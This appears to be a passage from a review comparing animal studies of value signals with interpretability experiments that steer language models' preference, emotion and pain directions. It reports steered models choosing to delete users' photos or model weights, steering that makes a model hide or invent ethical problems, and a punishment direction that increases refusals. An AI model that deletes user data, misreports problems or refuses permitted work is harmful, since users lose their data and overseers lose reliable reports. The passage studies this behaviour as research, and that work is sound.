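They later proposed that rats need the lateral area only when a choice depends on new information. In *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019) let 13 rats eat one of two foods before choosing between the two. Rats that had eaten the food they liked less tended to avoid it afterwards, while rats that had eaten their favourite often wanted more. The absolute correlation between the shift in choice and the rats' earlier preference was 0.56. When the researchers silenced the lateral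 area, the correlation fell to 0.095. Choices still shifted by similar amounts, but the direction no longer matched the earlier preference.

*Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, by Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), tested two kinds of novelty. When rats were offered familiar pairs of foods in new amounts, such as three pellets against eight, they immediately chose in line with their existing preferences, whether or not the lateral area was silenced. They could not have memorised a response to each offer, so habit does not easily explain the earlier results. When the rats chose between two familiar foods they had never compared, their preferences took time to settle, and silencing the lateral area made it harder for them to settle.

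New information explains the experiments by Gardner and colleagues well, but not the other rodent studies. Silencing still disrupted choices in the mice, which always chose between plain water and sugar water, and in the rats that chose between blackcurrant and lemon, whose flavour preferences stayed stable over four months. The studies also differed in how they silenced neurons, which exact area they targeted and whether they offered food or drink. The disagreement will be hard to settle until one laboratory varies these conditions within a single experiment.

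### What a causal test requires

These studies set a demanding standard for showing that a value signal drives choice, and it applies equally to steering a language model. A larger predicted change in value should produce a larger shift in choice, in the direction the researchers predicted. The effect should also be specific to value, which in the juice task means that ρ changes while η stays about the same. The chooser should still be able to perceive the options and carry out a choice.

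The experiment with 50 microamps meets the first three requirements best. Gore and colleagues checked perception and movement more thoroughly with their no-choice task, but they silenced an area, which cannot show that raising its signal would make an option more attractive. Even when an effect is graded, more current does not always produce more bias. The bias towards the juice with the wider range disappeared at 100 microamps, so a researcher who had tried only strong currents would have missed it.

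A signal that passed all these checks might still reflect a fixed liking for a particular juice that devaluation would not change. The pre-feeding experiment tested this most directly, because it changed a food's value to the rat and showed that the rat needed its lateral orbitofrontal cortex to choose accordingly.

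## Changing value signals inside language models

Steering a language model is like stimulating a brain region with a current, but it gives the experimenter much finer control. Researchers can record the whole residual stream, add one direction at the words that describe one option, and rerun the same prompt with nothing else changed. The results can still mislead, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt what a model writes.

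### Controls for steering

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested steering in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. To find a direction for Paris, for example, they averaged a model's activity on sentences about Paris and subtracted its activity on neutral sentences. They then added this direction to the model's activity while it read a neutral prompt, and measured how much more probable words about Paris became compared with words about Tokyo.

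A simple way to test steering is to add the direction at the same raw strength and relative depth in every model and measure only the probability of the target word's first token. Tested this way, steering seemed to work better in larger models. The effect grew steadily across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, which could look like an ability that emerges with size.

But the same raw strength is a different push in each model. If the residual stream has a length of 50 in one model and 200 in another, adding a direction of length 10 changes the first by 20% and the second by 5%. In the Qwen3 models, the raw direction amounted to between 12% and 27% of the residual stream, with no clear relation to size. Wu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction c of the model's own activity:

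h′ = h + c‖h‖d.

Here h is the residual stream, ‖h‖ is its length, and d is a direction of length 1.

For their other controls, they chose the layer and strength using some concepts and measured the effect on others, because trying many settings and reporting the best one will produce some effect by luck. The Paris direction had to favour Paris over Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. They also compared the scores with those for shuffled or made-up concepts and calculated confidence intervals.

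The table shows the share of concepts that passed the tests of direction in each Qwen3 model. The two rows come from different selection procedures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model size (billions of weights) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and strength fixed in advance | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Layer and strength chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

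With all the controls in place, steering worked at every model size, but its effect no longer clearly grew with size. The effect increased by 0.31 on a log-probability scale for each doubling in size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so moderate growth is still possible. Any one of three corrections, to the steering strength, the measure or the choice of settings, was enough to remove the apparent trend.

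The effect of steering rose with its strength, peaked, and then fell as the model's output deteriorated. Similarly, strong currents in monkeys no longer biased choices toward the juice with the wider range.

### A direction for preferred tasks

Gilg and colleagues, whose probe read task utilities in Gemma-3-27B, also tested whether the direction it used controls choice. They fitted the utilities to the model's choices of which task to complete, using 6,000 tasks that included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to choose its settings and kept 1,000 for testing.

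The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the utilities of new tasks, which fell only to 0.834 when the researchers tested it on topics they had left out of training. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.872. Probes trained on a text encoder, which makes no choices, did worse than the probes trained on either model, especially on new topics.

The probe's weights define a direction that Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. To steer Gemma, they added it at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. At a strength of 6% of the model's usual activity, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Random directions of the same strength had no effect. Under the logit rule, this is a change in βΔU from about −4.6 to 4.6, compared with a βΔU of 1.386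 for the person who chose juice over water 80% of the time.

These figures come from 150 pairs of tasks. The researchers chose the layer using another 50 pairs, which overlapped slightly with these, and they extended the range of strengths to 6% after seeing the main results. The exact percentages may therefore slightly overstate the effect, but a push of 5% already produced a swing of about 94 percentage points.

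The vector might still reflect what a task is about instead of how much the model favours it. To separate the two, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the model's tastes through the prompt. When they told it "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the signal for tasks about cheese shifted with the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.95.

In a harder version, the prompt described the model as loving cheese but finding maths tedious, or the reverse, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. The prompt did not specify which taste should take priority, yet the signal still correlated with the model's choices at 0.88. A third version changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character found a particular subject either fascinating or dull. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the signal changed more for the task on that subject than for any of the other 49 tasks.

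As monkeys tired of a reward, the activity of their orbitofrontal neurons changed in a similar way. But the monkeys' tastes changed because they had been drinking the reward, whereas the prompts specified what Gemma should like.

### Whose preferences the direction carries

Gilg and colleagues also gave Gemma the persona of Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. They took 500 harmful requests and wrote a harmless version of each on the same topic. For every request, they supplied a reply that fulfilled it and read the preference signal at the end. They repeated this with a text encoder that received the same conversations.

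| Signal for harmful tasks minus signal for harmless ones | Default assistant | "Evil" persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

If the preference vector simply represented harmlessness, the persona would not have reversed it. The words alone do not easily explain the reversal, because the encoder received the same words, including the persona description.

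The evidence is less clear at the end of the user's message in both models and at the end of the reply in Qwen, where the difference shrank towards zero but did not reverse. The encoder can also detect some changes in what a character favours. When the prompt ordered the model to lie, the encoder's signal for true and false statements reversed too.

The vector also controlled choice under other personas. Across six characters, including a mathematician and a slacker, steering moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95% on average. The assistant's probe also predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, even though the assistant's and the evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15.

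This is close to what we would expect from a simulated motive. Gemma seems to represent different characters' preferences partly on a shared scale and to act on the current values on that scale. The characters can share a scale without sharing a goal, just as people can use the same currency to buy different things.

A model with its own preferences might show traces of them under every persona. Gilg and colleagues looked for these traces by training a probe on one character and applying it to another. After they accounted for the second character's real preferences, the probe's predictions still had a correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the character it was trained on. Their correlation with the assistant's preferences was 0.29, about the same as with those of several other characters. The assistant therefore did not appear to be the common source of the characters' preferences,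 although the test might miss some other underlying motive.

Prompted characters may also differ from those trained into a model's weights. When the researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the assistant's probe could not predict the sadist's preferences (correlation −0.10), and the sadist's probe could not predict the assistant's (0.05). But in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe predicted the preferences of all eleven trained characters better than the assistant's own preferences did. The two models differed in size, design and training, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

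Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared how models express values, such as respect for tradition, with and without being prompted to. Prompted and unprompted expression shared some internal components. But the part found only in prompted expression also made models follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. A direction taken from a prompted character could therefore increase obedience along with the intended value.

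The preference vector is less likely to reflect obedience, because Gilg and colleagues trained the probe without any persona prompt. Steering could also make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, against its instructions. Still, a model without a persona prompt is usually playing the assistant, so any preference it shows may belong to that character. Berg and Kaiser similarly note about their own work that nobody knows whether any representation of pleasantness or unpleasantness belongs exclusively to the model.

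### Emotion and preference in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues derived their directions from stories instead of choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activity, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text.

They then asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time. They presented every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons, and summarised the results as Elo scores. Being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. When Claude read the name of an activity, the strength of the "blissful" direction correlated with the activity's score at 0.71, and the strength of the "hostile" direction correlated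 with it at −0.74.

To test cause and effect, the researchers steered half of the activities and left the rest alone. Steering with the "blissful" direction raised an activity's score by 212 points, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered it by an average of 303. If two activities started with equal scores, Claude would choose the steered one about 77% of the time after "blissful" steering and about 15% of the time after "hostile" steering.

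The researchers repeated this with 35 emotions. Emotions that had correlated more strongly with Claude's preferences before steering changed those preferences more when added. The correlation was 0.85, a much closer match than Ballesta and colleagues found between predicted and actual shifts in monkeys' choices. Many of the 35 emotions differ mainly in how pleasant they are, so they don't amount to 35 independent tests.

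The push was also large, at half the usual length of the residual stream, whereas the main experiment on Gemma used at most 6%. And Claude only stated which activity it would prefer, without having to do it.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state in Claude's activity that persisted the way hunger usually lasts until a person eats. The emotion signals mostly followed the emotion relevant to the current phrase. If a passage described one friend as calm and another as upset, the "calm" signal rose again when the text returned to the first friend. In conversations where the signals at the end of a user's message should differ from those just before Claude's reply, the two were only weakly correlated (0.11).

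The researchers tried to find a lasting state by training another probe on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their emotions or talked about something else. Depending on the type of dialogue, it identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

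The absence of a lasting signal does not rule out a motive. A person can like juice while thinking about train times, as long as the preference returns when juice is on offer. A transformer can also store information about earlier text and retrieve it through attention, which could explain how a "zone" stayed attractive after Berg and Kaiser stopped steering. Such storage lasts only as long as the text remains in the model's input, so a more permanent preference would have to be in the weights.

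### Pain and pleasure in the points game

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) examined the first 16 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers as the model played the game devised by Keeling and colleagues. In this game, picking 3 earns the most points but may bring pain.

In Gemma's first two layers, a linear probe could perfectly distinguish prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure. This is little evidence about motives, because the prompts contained the words "pain" and "pleasure". A simple model that counted words scored only 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those words alone should have allowed a perfect score, so the lower score probably reflects how the word-counting model was fitted rather than anything deeper in Gemma.

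The probes could also estimate how intense the pain was. In the best layer, their estimates accounted for 80% of the variation in its numerical rating, although Bianco and Shiller trained and tested them on the same prompts. But Gemma barely used this information in its choices. It almost never picked 3 when that brought pain, whether the pain was 1 or 10 on the scale. It gave up a point for pleasure in 97% of trials when a number described the intensity, but in 1 of 400 when words did.

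Bianco and Shiller then steered the model from pain towards pleasure and measured its preference for answering 2 over 3. Steering worked best at the output of the attention mechanism in layer 14.

| Steering at the best site | Average log-odds of 2 over 3 | Corresponding chance of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards pain | −0.94 | 28% |
| None | 1.25 | 78% |
| Strongest push towards pleasure | 3.25 | 96% |

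The direction can therefore influence the answer, but weak steering in the later layers had almost no effect. At layer 13, strong steering had the opposite of the expected effect. Strong steering may put a network into states it never reaches when it reads text, so effects that appear only under strong steering are weak evidence about how the network normally chooses.

Removing the direction from layer 15 lowered the log-odds from 1.25 to 1.125, a fall in probability from 78% to 75%. Replacing the activity there with the average for pain or pleasure changed nothing. Bianco and Shiller suggest that several parts of the network carry the relevant information. Another possible explanation is that the model makes little use of this direction at that layer.

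Better prompts could separate a word's topic from whether the situation is good or bad. A model may respond to the word "rejected", for example, whether or not the rejection is bad news. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) used pairs of prompts on the same topic that differed only in how positive or negative they were. The effect reversed direction more often than chance, and steering also worked. With a similar design, prompts for the points game could describe pain without using the word "pain".

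### Signals that track success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) define value as the chance that a model's answer will be correct, so their "value neurons" track something different from the value of juice. They trained a probe to predict this chance from the model's activity before it began to answer. The probe could do this using fewer than 1% of the numbers in a layer's activity, which they call neurons.

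They also found "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. In the model, these neurons track how each paragraph of reasoning changes the chance of success:

δ = γV(after) − V(before).

V is the chance of a correct answer, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, a paragraph that raises the chance from 30% to 80% gives δ = 0.5, and a mistake that lowers it from 80% to 20% gives −0.6. When the researchers used these neurons to choose between possible next steps, three models solved an average of 72% of mathematics problems, compared with 66% with random choices.

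Xu and colleagues then set 1% of the neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to zero.

| Test | Before | After zeroing value neurons in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall, first test | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall, second test | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing the same number of random neurons had little effect on competition mathematics. Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the value neurons matter for reasoning and may specifically concern reward. But long calculations are also more fragile than short factual answers, because a small error in one step can ruin all the later ones. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and warn that probes trained on other answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons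 may simply have unusually large activity.

Predictions of success can also rely on simple cues. Across four models and two tests, value neurons scored a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time. Question length alone did so 62% of the time. The 67% figure also uses the number of neurons that worked best for each result, which favours the value neurons.

Even a signal that perfectly predicted correctness would not show that the model wants to be correct. A student can accurately predict a good grade in a subject they don't care about. Researchers could test whether the signal tracks correctness or preference by offering the model an outcome it prefers in return for a wrong answer. As the model approached the right answer, a signal for correctness would still rise, while a signal for what the model favours should fall.

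*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a more general signal of progress, a direction in Qwen3-8B that distinguishes text written before a model meets a criterion from text written after. The direction scored above 0.95 out of 1 on criteria the researchers had not used to construct it. Steering along it might therefore make a model more persistent without changing the model's goal.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* examined what happens to such a signal when a model learns a new goal. The researchers trained language models to move through mazes made of emoji with no obvious good or bad associations. One emoji brought a reward and another a punishment. They then averaged the models' activity on moves that led to each emoji and got two directions that were almost exact opposites.

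These directions also affected behaviour outside the maze. Adding the punishment direction made models describe themselves more negatively, express more doubt, refuse more requests and abandon lines of reasoning too often. It also made words about failure and impossibility more likely. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Swapping the rewarded and punished emoji produced similar results, so the emoji's meanings probably do not explain these effects.

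Steering with the same directions worked in models never trained on the maze, so the training had apparently connected the maze to an existing representation of how well things were going. The paper calls this functional welfare, meaning how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and does not claim that the models experience anything. *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* describes the maze as only "mostly" neutral, since a model may have some associations even with office supplies.

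The effects largely remained when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. So a system can link success in a task to this direction by copying, without receiving any reward. The direction is evidence that the model represents success, but researchers can't use it to tell whether the model learned by imitating choices or from their consequences. The model might also be tracking how well a character is doing. To check, researchers could have the model read about another player in the maze whose goal is to reach the punished emoji.

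### Does steering change wants or descriptions?

A diner may order soup because a friend says it is fresh, which changes how the diner would describe the soup, or because they are short of salt, which changes how much they want it. Steering could change a model's choices in either way. If it only makes a model rate a task as easier or more helpful, the model's motives may be unchanged.

Steering can change how a model describes things. Gilg and colleagues wrote business requests that contained an ethical problem, such as a finance chief's email telling a friend about an unannounced takeover. When they added the preference vector at the words describing the problem, Gemma became less likely to point it out. When they subtracted the vector at the corresponding words in harmless requests, Gemma reported nonexistent problems 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered at other words in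 the same requests. The vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it encodes more than preferences between tasks.

But no description that stays the same across personas explains all the results. If adding the vector made a task seem more harmless, the evil persona should have wanted it less. Instead, that persona tended to choose whichever task the researchers steered it towards, harmful or harmless. The vector could still carry a description that depends on the character, such as "this is my kind of task", but that is close to wanting the task, at least for a simulated motive.

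Steering might also make the model name a task regardless of the task's value. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out explanations based on how much a task stands out. A simple check would be to ask the model which task it would rather avoid. If steering makes a task more attractive, the model should name the other one. If steering only makes the task stand out, the model should name the steered task whether it is asked which task it would choose or which it would avoid.

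Researchers could also ask the steered model how long each task would take, how difficult it is and whether it could hurt anyone. If the model's choice changed but these answers didn't, that would suggest that the task's value had changed. They could then ask which task a person with the opposite tastes would choose. If the model predicts that this person would also choose the steered task, the vector may have made the task seem good for everyone, much as steering seemed to make a zone attractive to both the model and Maya.

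### Comparison with the animal experiments

The experiment on Gemma shifted choices in the predicted direction, and by far more than stimulation did in monkeys. However, even a shift this large could still come from something other than a change in value.

To check whether steering is specific to value, researchers could weakly steer choices between pairs of tasks with different starting preferences. Under the logit rule, adding to a task's value should change βΔU by the same amount for every pair. The table compares an increase of 1 in βΔU with steering that ignores value and makes the model choose the steered task 46% of the time.

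| Chance of choosing the task before steering | After an increase in its value | If steering sometimes forces the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 57% |
| 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 80% | 92% | 89% |

The two explanations make the same prediction for evenly matched tasks, but their predictions differ by 17 percentage points for a task the model usually rejects. Very strong steering would hide this difference because it pushes nearly all choice probabilities to 1% or 99%.

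Gemma also seemed to have a limit on how attractive a task could become. When the researchers changed the value signal for only one of two harmless tasks, lowering it had a strong effect, but raising it had only a small one. They suggest that Gemma already assigned a high value to most harmless tasks. Ballesta and colleagues gave a similar explanation for neurons that were already firing fast.

Another parallel is the difference between signals for offers and signals for a choice. Steering the words of each task worked best in layers 17 to 26. To find where the choice was stored, Gilg and colleagues swapped the order of two tasks, recorded Gemma's activity at the end of the user's message, and pasted it into a run with the original order. Doing this in every layer reversed 57% of choices. Doing it in a single layer reversed more than half only in layers 28 to 34.

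The pasted activity carried information about both the chosen task and its position. When the researchers pasted it into prompts with unrelated tasks, it reversed about 31% of choices, compared with 84% for the original tasks in the same experiment. Activity at the end of the message therefore partly resembles that of the chosen-juice cells in monkeys, while the earlier activity is a better candidate for representing the value of each offer.

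Gemma made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs after the researchers removed the preference vector, even when they removed it from the layer where steering worked best. Other directions may carry enough information to support the choice, much as Gardner and colleagues proposed for circuits in the rat brain. But removing random directions changed between 4% and 25% of Gemma's choices, more than removing the preference vector did. Until someone explains this odd result, the experiment is weak evidence about which directions Gemma's choices depend on.

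In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering produced a swing of only 6 percentage points. The test used only 10 pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only some parts of the network, which may make steering one direction less effective. With those two caveats, the result resembles the finding that two areas of the rat brain carried value signals the rats did not need in order to choose.

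The pre-feeding experiment in rats remains a harder test than any of these. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model using the workshop with the dax and the wug. If the preference signal for the dax fell after red tokens began to lose points, and the model stopped using the dax, researchers could restore the signal to its earlier level. If the model's choices depend on this signal, it should start using the dax again, while still reporting correctly that the dax makes red tokens and that red tokens lose points.

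## Agreement between mechanism, choice and report: the case of pain

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that explaining a system that processes information takes more than one level of description. He distinguished three: what the system computes, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. A child and a pocket calculator compute the same thing when they both find that 27 + 15 is 42. But the child adds 7 and 5, carries the 1 and adds the tens, while the calculator adds in binary on a chip. Mistakes can reveal the difference in procedure. For example, a child who forgets to carry the 1 answers 32, an error that a working calculator doesn't make.

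In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr called the levels "nearly independent", though he counted four at the time. He thought the problem generally determines the computation, while the mechanism depends on the available hardware. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying language models at Marr's levels, using methods from cognitive science at each.

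Two systems might share a motive in the way that the child and the calculator share addition, or sharing a motive might require a closer match. Philosophers have long debated which of these is true of pain, and researchers have recently compared pain-related activity in language models with the models' choices and reports.

### Same role or same mechanism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a desire because of the part it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. In people, activity in certain nerve fibres might play the part of pain. On this view, the encyclopedia adds, a Martian made of silicon could also be in pain if one of its states had the right causes and effects.

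People already judge from behaviour whether an animal is in pain. An owner who sees a dog limp, guard its paw and lick it concludes that the paw hurts, without knowing anything about the dog's nerves. If pain required human nerve fibres, a Martian without them could not be in pain, however closely it behaved like the dog. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes the alternative view that one kind of mental state corresponds to many kinds of physical state.

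Those who require a similar mechanism can reply that researchers see what a system does only in some situations and have to guess the rest of the role. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one give the same reading in any kitchen, but mercury freezes at −39°C, and only someone who knew what was inside them would have predicted that their readings would differ somewhere colder. Systems with similar mechanisms are more likely to keep behaving alike in situations nobody has tried.

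Pain's role may also involve the body. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper about consciousness, divides Marr's hardware level into a system's internal causal structure, the functions of the organism, and the organism's connection with its environment. A language model might process information about harm much as an animal does, but it would still have no body for pain to protect.

A state is a motive because of its effects on behaviour, so two systems with different hardware can share a motive. The procedure each system uses matters mainly as evidence of what it would do in new situations.

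### What pain does in animals

Pain has several roles in animals, and researchers can test for each. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) cites much of the relevant work. Animals avoid what hurts them and protect injured parts of their bodies. They weigh pain against other things they want. Hermit crabs, for example, put up with stronger shocks to keep a better shell. Animals also learn from pain. Goldfish and trout, for example, learn to avoid shocks.

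Animals in pain also seek relief. Lame chickens choose feed that contains a painkiller, and rats with arthritis give themselves opiates. How much an animal takes can depend on the severity of its condition, which helps to show that it takes the drug for pain relief and not just for the taste. Similarly, patients given a placebo after surgery ask for additional painkillers more often than patients given an effective drug.

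Pain can also make animals passive. Animals that have received shocks they could not escape may fail to use an exit when one becomes available. An animal that doesn't try to escape may therefore still be in pain, although one of the main reasons to think so is missing.

### Finding a direction for pain

Tagliabue and colleagues looked for pain in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 sentences, half about physical injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, or repeated failure. The other half were about fear, anger and disgust, bad news, painless bodily sensations, or neutral events such as a train entering a station. Each sentence ended with "I feel:", and the researchers recorded the residual stream at that point.

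They then calculated

v = (average activity for pain sentences) − (average activity for control sentences)

and removed from v the patterns that varied most among the control sentences. The result is a direction, and a sentence scores high if its activity lies far along it. On sentences left out of the calculation, a random pain sentence scored above a random control sentence at least 91% of the time in every model. This held for models with and without post-training, so the direction probably forms in pre-training.

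Sentences about injuries that did not hurt scored lower than pain sentences but higher than the other controls. The direction therefore carries some information about injury as well as pain.

The pain direction may also be less distinct from other unpleasant states than it looks. Its cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. But the control sentences included fear and negative emotion, so subtracting their average removed much of what pain shares with them. When the researchers compared every state with neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

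Adding the direction to a model's activity changed what it wrote after neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As the direction was added more strongly, all 25 models moved from expressing vague discomfort to calling themselves worthless or a failure, though they rarely mentioned the body. Most eventually produced repetition or nonsense. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that bodily pain may matter less in the models' training, or that a system without a body has little use for it. The second suggestion fits Marr's view that the problem determines the computation.

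### Whose pain the direction tracks

An animal's own injury motivates it differently from the sight of another animal's injury. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore measured the pain signal in 420 short conversations, just before the model would reply. In some, the user insulted the model, rejected its work or tried to make it doubt itself. In others, the user described their own grief, abuse or physical pain.

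| Conversation | Pain signal | Fear signal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 |
| User's own suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 |

Both signals were measured in standard deviations from each model's average. In all 25 models, the pain signal was higher for harm aimed at the model than for the user's suffering. The fear signal was, on average, higher for the user's suffering. Lake (2026), in *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models*, reports Berg's comment that the models seemed to respond strongly only to their own "pain".

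But insults and grief differ in more than their target. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) kept the wording of 20 insults and threats the same and changed only their target. He presented each as addressed to the assistant, as something the user was about to say to a coworker, or as something the user's partner had said to the user. The table shows how far each version raised the pain signal above its level for neutral requests with the same framing. Ferrara measured the signal in the late layers where the direction best separated pain from other sentences.

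| Target of the insult or threat | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 4.4 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Coworker | 8.5 | 24.8 | 5.0 |
| User | 6.6 | 15.8 | 6.6 |

In these layers, harm aimed at the model raised the signal least, which contradicts the claim that the direction responds specifically to harm to the model. Ferrara then rebuilt the direction at every layer. Harm aimed at the model clearly raised the signal most in 3 of 32 layers in Llama, 6 of 28 in the smaller Qwen model and 15 of 64 in the larger one, and most of these layers were in the first half of the network. At the middle layers that Tagliabue and colleagues had used for their comparison, it raised the signal most in the smaller Qwen model and tied with harm to the coworker in the other two models.

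Ferrara's comparison is the cleaner test of whose harm matters, although it uses only 20 sentences. Relative to matched controls, first-person sentences about pain scored about twice as high as third-person ones, a difference too large for pronouns alone to explain. This suggests that the direction reflects more than the topic of pain.

The signal may reflect the state of whoever is about to speak. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant insulted the user, the signal was still high just before the user's reply. It also hardly changed when the model played a nurse, a masochist or a talking teapot. When the insults were lines in a book the user was writing, the difference between harm and suffering shrank to about a fifth of its original size. These results would be expected if the model used the signal to predict how an insulted speaker would reply, in which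 case the signal would be part of a simulated motive. The researchers say they could not tell whether the models fully adopted the characters.

### Buttons that delete photographs

Tagliabue and colleagues next tested whether the direction affects choices, using versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights. They first fine-tuned the models to stop denying that they have feelings, because the denials kept the larger models from engaging with the task. Each model then had a short conversation with a user and had to press one of two buttons with arbitrary names, such as "violet" and "yellow".

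In the original design, one button was described as relieving the model's pain, sometimes by harming someone else, and the other usually did nothing. When relief would delete the user's poems and photos of their children, the 32-billion-weight model chose it 55% of the time with steering and 0% without. This looks like the behavior of an animal that gives up a lot to get a painkiller.

The 31 October 2026 version of the paper adds tests in which the harmful button offers no relief. The table shows how often the 32-billion-weight model chose the harmful deletion.

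| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete another model's weights or do nothing | 0% | 21% | 44% | 58% |
| Delete its own weights or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
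| Delete the user's photos or their spam folder | 0% | 19% | 61% | 94% |

In the 72-billion-weight model, steering raised the first of these rates from 0% to 51%. Across the tests without a promise of relief, steered models chose harmful deletions 51–94% of the time, compared with 0–5% without steering. The effect was specific to pain mainly when the alternative was a harmless action; when the alternative was a button that did nothing, sadness often had a similar effect.

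Relief does not explain these choices. The model deleted the photos more often when the button offered no relief (75%) than when it did (55%). Steering also reduced how often it accepted relief that harmed nobody, from 86% to 56%. Models were less likely to press a button again if the first press had really switched off the pain direction, but the same was true of random directions. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm rather than making them try to escape pain.

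The steered model also didn't seem to have a preference for the harm. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the unsteered model always named a different button for each question. The steered model named the harmful button for both questions on 52% of prompts, and never called it better while calling the harmless one worse.

Another possible explanation is that the steered model picks the description that best fits pain. The direction makes words about hurt and loss more likely, and losing photos of one's children fits them better than turning on a lamp. This would explain why the model named the same button as both better and worse, and why steering did not make it lie to users, which a general loss of harm avoidance might do. A test could describe equally harmful actions in emotional and in dry language to see whether the steered model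 prefers the emotional description.

The effect also depends on the strength of the steering and the order of the buttons. Steering changed few choices at half the usual strength, and at one and a half times the usual strength, the model's choices depended on which button came first. Ferrara found a strong effect of order even at the usual strength. In his rerun with the unmodified 32-billion-weight model, steering made the model choose the button that gave relief but deleted the user's files in 67% of trials when the prompt described that button first, and in 9% when it came second. Averaging over both orders, he did confirm that pain led to far more deletions than sadness when the alternative was a lamp.

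Without steering, the model never chose the harm-only button in 560 attempts across 140 conversations where users insulted, dismissed or misled it. The steered choices may therefore reflect a state that the model does not reach in ordinary use.

### Injected pain and self-report

Ferrara tested whether models can report the state that changes their choices. He added the pain direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. In a control, the model reread the same conversation with no direction added, so it could base its answer only on the words it had written.

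Qwen2.5-32B never reported the injected pain in 2,880 trials, which covered 120 tasks, three wordings of the question and four strengths, with and without the fine-tuning against denials. Of the two smaller models, only one named pain, and in only one condition. It did so in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 when it had only the text.

At about the strength used in the button task, keeping the direction active during the question made little difference, and models named pain at most 1.9% of the time. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 38% of its reports about itself, but also in 38% of its judgments of a neutral passage's tone, so steering had affected its descriptions more generally.

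The information was still present when the models answered. A linear probe distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with 98–100% accuracy, compared with 58–77% when only the text could provide clues. The state could also show in the models' answers. At the highest steering strength, unsteered models described 15–79% of the steered answers as expressing pain, depending on which model had written them.

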